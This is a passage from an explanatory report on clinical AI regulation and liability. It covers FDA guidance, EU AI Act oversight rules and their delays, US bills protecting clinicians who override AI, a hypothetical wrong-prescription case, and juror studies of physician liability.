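The main federal rules concern how a tool works more than what patients know about it. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the 21st Century Cures Act's exemption for software whose reasoning clinicians can check. The agency had treated software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options as a medical device. Under one change, it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

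The change is understandable, because adding bad options to a list does not make anyone safer. But it increases the hospital's responsibility, because more tools can reach doctors without outside review. This relies on doctors to check the reasoning, and experiments with faulty advice suggest that they often won't catch the error.

A federal anti-discrimination rule issued in 2024 requires hospitals and other health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the tools' risk of discrimination. This duty began in May 2025, and the federal health department's civil rights office is responsible for enforcing it. The duty resembles a narrow form of ethics review. It would have covered the question about non-white patients that Stanford's artery project left open,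 but a tool that works equally badly for everyone does not violate the rule.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on overrides. Its *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

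The word "authority" could matter most to nurses. At St. Rose, a supervisor and a protocol, rather than the software, kept Adam Hart from withholding fluids, so a better stop button would have made no difference. A European hospital that assigned oversight of an alert to its bedside nurses would have to let them act on their doubts.

Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned to judge AI output critically, but faulty advice still lowered their scores. A company could meet Article 14's awareness requirement with a warning in the manual. Testing whether clinicians notice planted errors would be a much better standard, but the article does not require it.

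The vast majority of AI medical devices count as high-risk because the EU's medical device rules require an outside body to assess them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves are exempt. Manufacturers' associations lobbied for AI requirements to apply only through the device rules, and the European Parliament proposed a version of this, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules.

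The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also delayed the high-risk requirements. They will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, which include emergency patient triage. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. This is a real problem because manufacturers cannot show that they meet standards that have not been written, but hospitals are already buying these tools.

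Many of those tools may stay outside the rules after 2028. The requirements will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private hospital could therefore spend years using an alert bought in 2027 without the vendor having to meet Article 14. Hospitals can avoid this by putting the same requirements in their contracts.

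The European Union also softened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. The rules for medical devices could change again. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 that the AI Act should apply to these devices only to a limited extent, with the device rules as the main framework. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote in December on revising the device rules.

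### Bills to protect clinicians who override AI

American lawmakers have tried to give clinicians a legal right to override AI, so far without success at the federal level. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in October 2025. It would require employers to let health professionals promptly override an AI output when they judge this appropriate for the patient, and to train them in how to do so and in the tool's limits. Each employer would also need a committee on these tools that meets every quarter and has at least as many non-managers as managers.

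The bill would bar employers from punishing a professional for an override that followed these rules, including through a worse schedule or a poor performance review. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. Many hospitals would probably find the committee more burdensome than the ban on punishment, since most already say that clinicians make the final decision.

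The bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often an individual professional overrides AI. This addresses the fear that a hospital could rank nurses by how often they comply. A hospital could still review how well the tool performs, which it needs to do to learn from overrides. But the ban has an exception for malpractice cases, so a patient's lawyer might still obtain the data on individuals.

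LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, its supporters could reintroduce it in the new Congress.

A similar California bill, AB 2575, got much further. The legislature passed it on 31 August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). National Nurses United, which published *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, had sponsored the bill, while hospital companies, health insurers and technology groups had opposed it. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom did sign other AI bills, including limits on using AI to dismiss, override or monitor workers.

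AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding a clinical AI tool or for relying on one. Protecting both choices was sensible, because a nurse who can be punished for only one of them will tend to make the other. The federal bill protects only overrides. Under AB 2575, workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except any that required them to accept an AI output.

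That distinction might have been hard to apply to Melissa Beebe's case at UC Davis. A rule that nurses must follow the sepsis alert would clearly not have counted, but a rule that they must draw blood from every patient with suspected sepsis might have, even if the software identified those patients. The state's Labor Commissioner would have had to settle such disputes.

Earlier versions of the bill also required giving health workers information about the AI tools they use, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final text dropped that requirement but kept a section on lawsuits, which may have mattered as much as the protection for workers.

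### One wrong prescription

Suppose a woman with pneumonia is allergic to penicillin, but the allergy is recorded only in a scanned letter that the hospital's AI assistant cannot read. The assistant suggests amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient has a severe reaction.

| Law or bill | Would it apply? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | No, because the suggestion went to the doctor | Nothing |
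| Texas SB 1188 | Yes | The doctor tells the patient about the AI and reviews the records it creates |
| Texas HB 149 | Yes, on the broader reading | The provider gives the patient a notice by the day treatment begins |
| Federal anti-discrimination rule | Only if the tool discriminates, for example by sex or age | The hospital makes reasonable efforts to reduce that risk |
| EU AI Act | From August 2028, if the assistant is a high-risk device and not exempt as an older system | The vendor enables the doctor to understand the tool's limits and override it |
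| Right to Override Act (not passed) | Yes, in part | The hospital trains the doctor in the tool's limits |
| California AB 2575 (vetoed) | Yes, if the patient sued the hospital or vendor | Neither could escape liability just because the doctor failed to override the tool |

The EU rule and the federal bill come closest to preventing the injury, because a doctor who knew that the assistant could not read scanned letters would have had a reason to open them. The Texas notices might have prompted the patient to mention her allergy, but someone should have asked her about it anyway.

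None of the laws in force would cover the patient's treatment costs. Penalties under the Texas laws go to the state. To get compensation, she would probably have to sue for malpractice, under rules that courts developed long before clinical AI.

### Malpractice and the doctor as the last check

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below what a reasonable clinician would have provided, and that this caused the injury. In the example, the doctor would probably lose, because a reasonable doctor asks about allergies before prescribing penicillin, whatever the software suggests.

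The patient might also argue that she never gave informed consent. Sara Gerke told Medical Economics that a duty to disclose the use of AI may arise if the patient asks directly or if the AI is material to a decision about surgery or treatment. An assistant that chose the drug could well be material. Gerke suggests that the duty to explain should grow with the AI's influence on the decision, but says there are no clear standards yet.

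Court decisions on injuries from AI advice are also scarce, so doctors, hospitals and vendors have to guess how a court would divide the blame. The scarcity does not mean that there have been few injuries, because many malpractice claims settle privately.

The hospital and the vendor may share responsibility for the wrong prescription. The vendor could have warned users about scanned letters, and the hospital could have found the problem in a local test. But each might argue that the doctor's failure to catch the error was a "superseding cause", meaning a later act that breaks the link between its own conduct and the injury. Suppose a jury put the patient's losses at $500,000 and the vendor's share of the fault at 20%. The vendor would be responsible for $100,000, or for nothing if the court accepted this defence.

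AB 2575 would have removed the defence in such cases. It would not have made vendors liable for every mistake, because a vendor could still have argued that the doctor was mostly at fault or that it had given the hospital clear warnings. California law already prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but after the veto a vendor can still try to blame the doctor who trusted the software.

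The defence has some merit when the error was obvious and the doctor had time to check. It is much weaker when the vendor sold the tool on the promise of saving that time. A hospital that expects doctors to approve 40 drafts an hour has effectively decided that they will not read them closely, so it seems unfair to let the hospital rely on their review in court. Making vendors and hospitals share the cost would also give them a reason to fix a fault once for everyone, which no individual doctor can do.

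### Blame for following and for refusing

Doctors can get into trouble whether they follow the software's advice or dismiss it. In the example, the doctor followed wrong advice. If the software had correctly warned about the allergy and the doctor had dismissed the warning, the patient's lawyer could show the jury a record of both, which would not exist without the software.

Hindsight makes this worse for alerts. Most of the Epic sepsis alerts at Michigan were false, so a doctor who dismissed one at random would usually have been right. But patients do not sue over ignored false alarms, so a jury would hear only about a correct alert that the doctor dismissed.

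Experiments suggest how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

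The experiment's results are better for doctors who use AI than many lawyers expected, because participants did not punish them simply for trusting a machine. The results also suggest that doctors are safest when they follow AI advice that matches what most doctors would do anyway. They are less reassuring for cases where a tool is most useful, when it detects something most doctors would miss.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Bernstein and colleagues, tested the opposite error. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI tool had found the problem than if the tool had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake in both versions. A hospital that buys a sensitive AI tool may therefore increase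 its radiologists' legal risk even if the tool improves their accuracy. Radiologists may respond by ordering more scans and biopsies to protect themselves.

In a 2026 study, people blamed hospitals more for a missed diagnosis when AI was involved, unless doctors were closely involved in the decision. This gives hospitals a good reason to keep doctors involved, but it also tempts them to have doctors sign every AI result without properly reviewing it. That could move blame from the hospital to the doctor without making any patient safer. Courts could discourage this by asking how long the doctor had for each review and how often doctors at that hospital changed the result.

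All of these participants judged short written cases, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Real trials could weaken or strengthen the effects. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling participants how often the tool raised false alarms helped the radiologist. A doctor accused of ignoring a correct sepsis alert at Michigan would want the jury to know how many alerts there were false, and could prove it only because someone had counted them.
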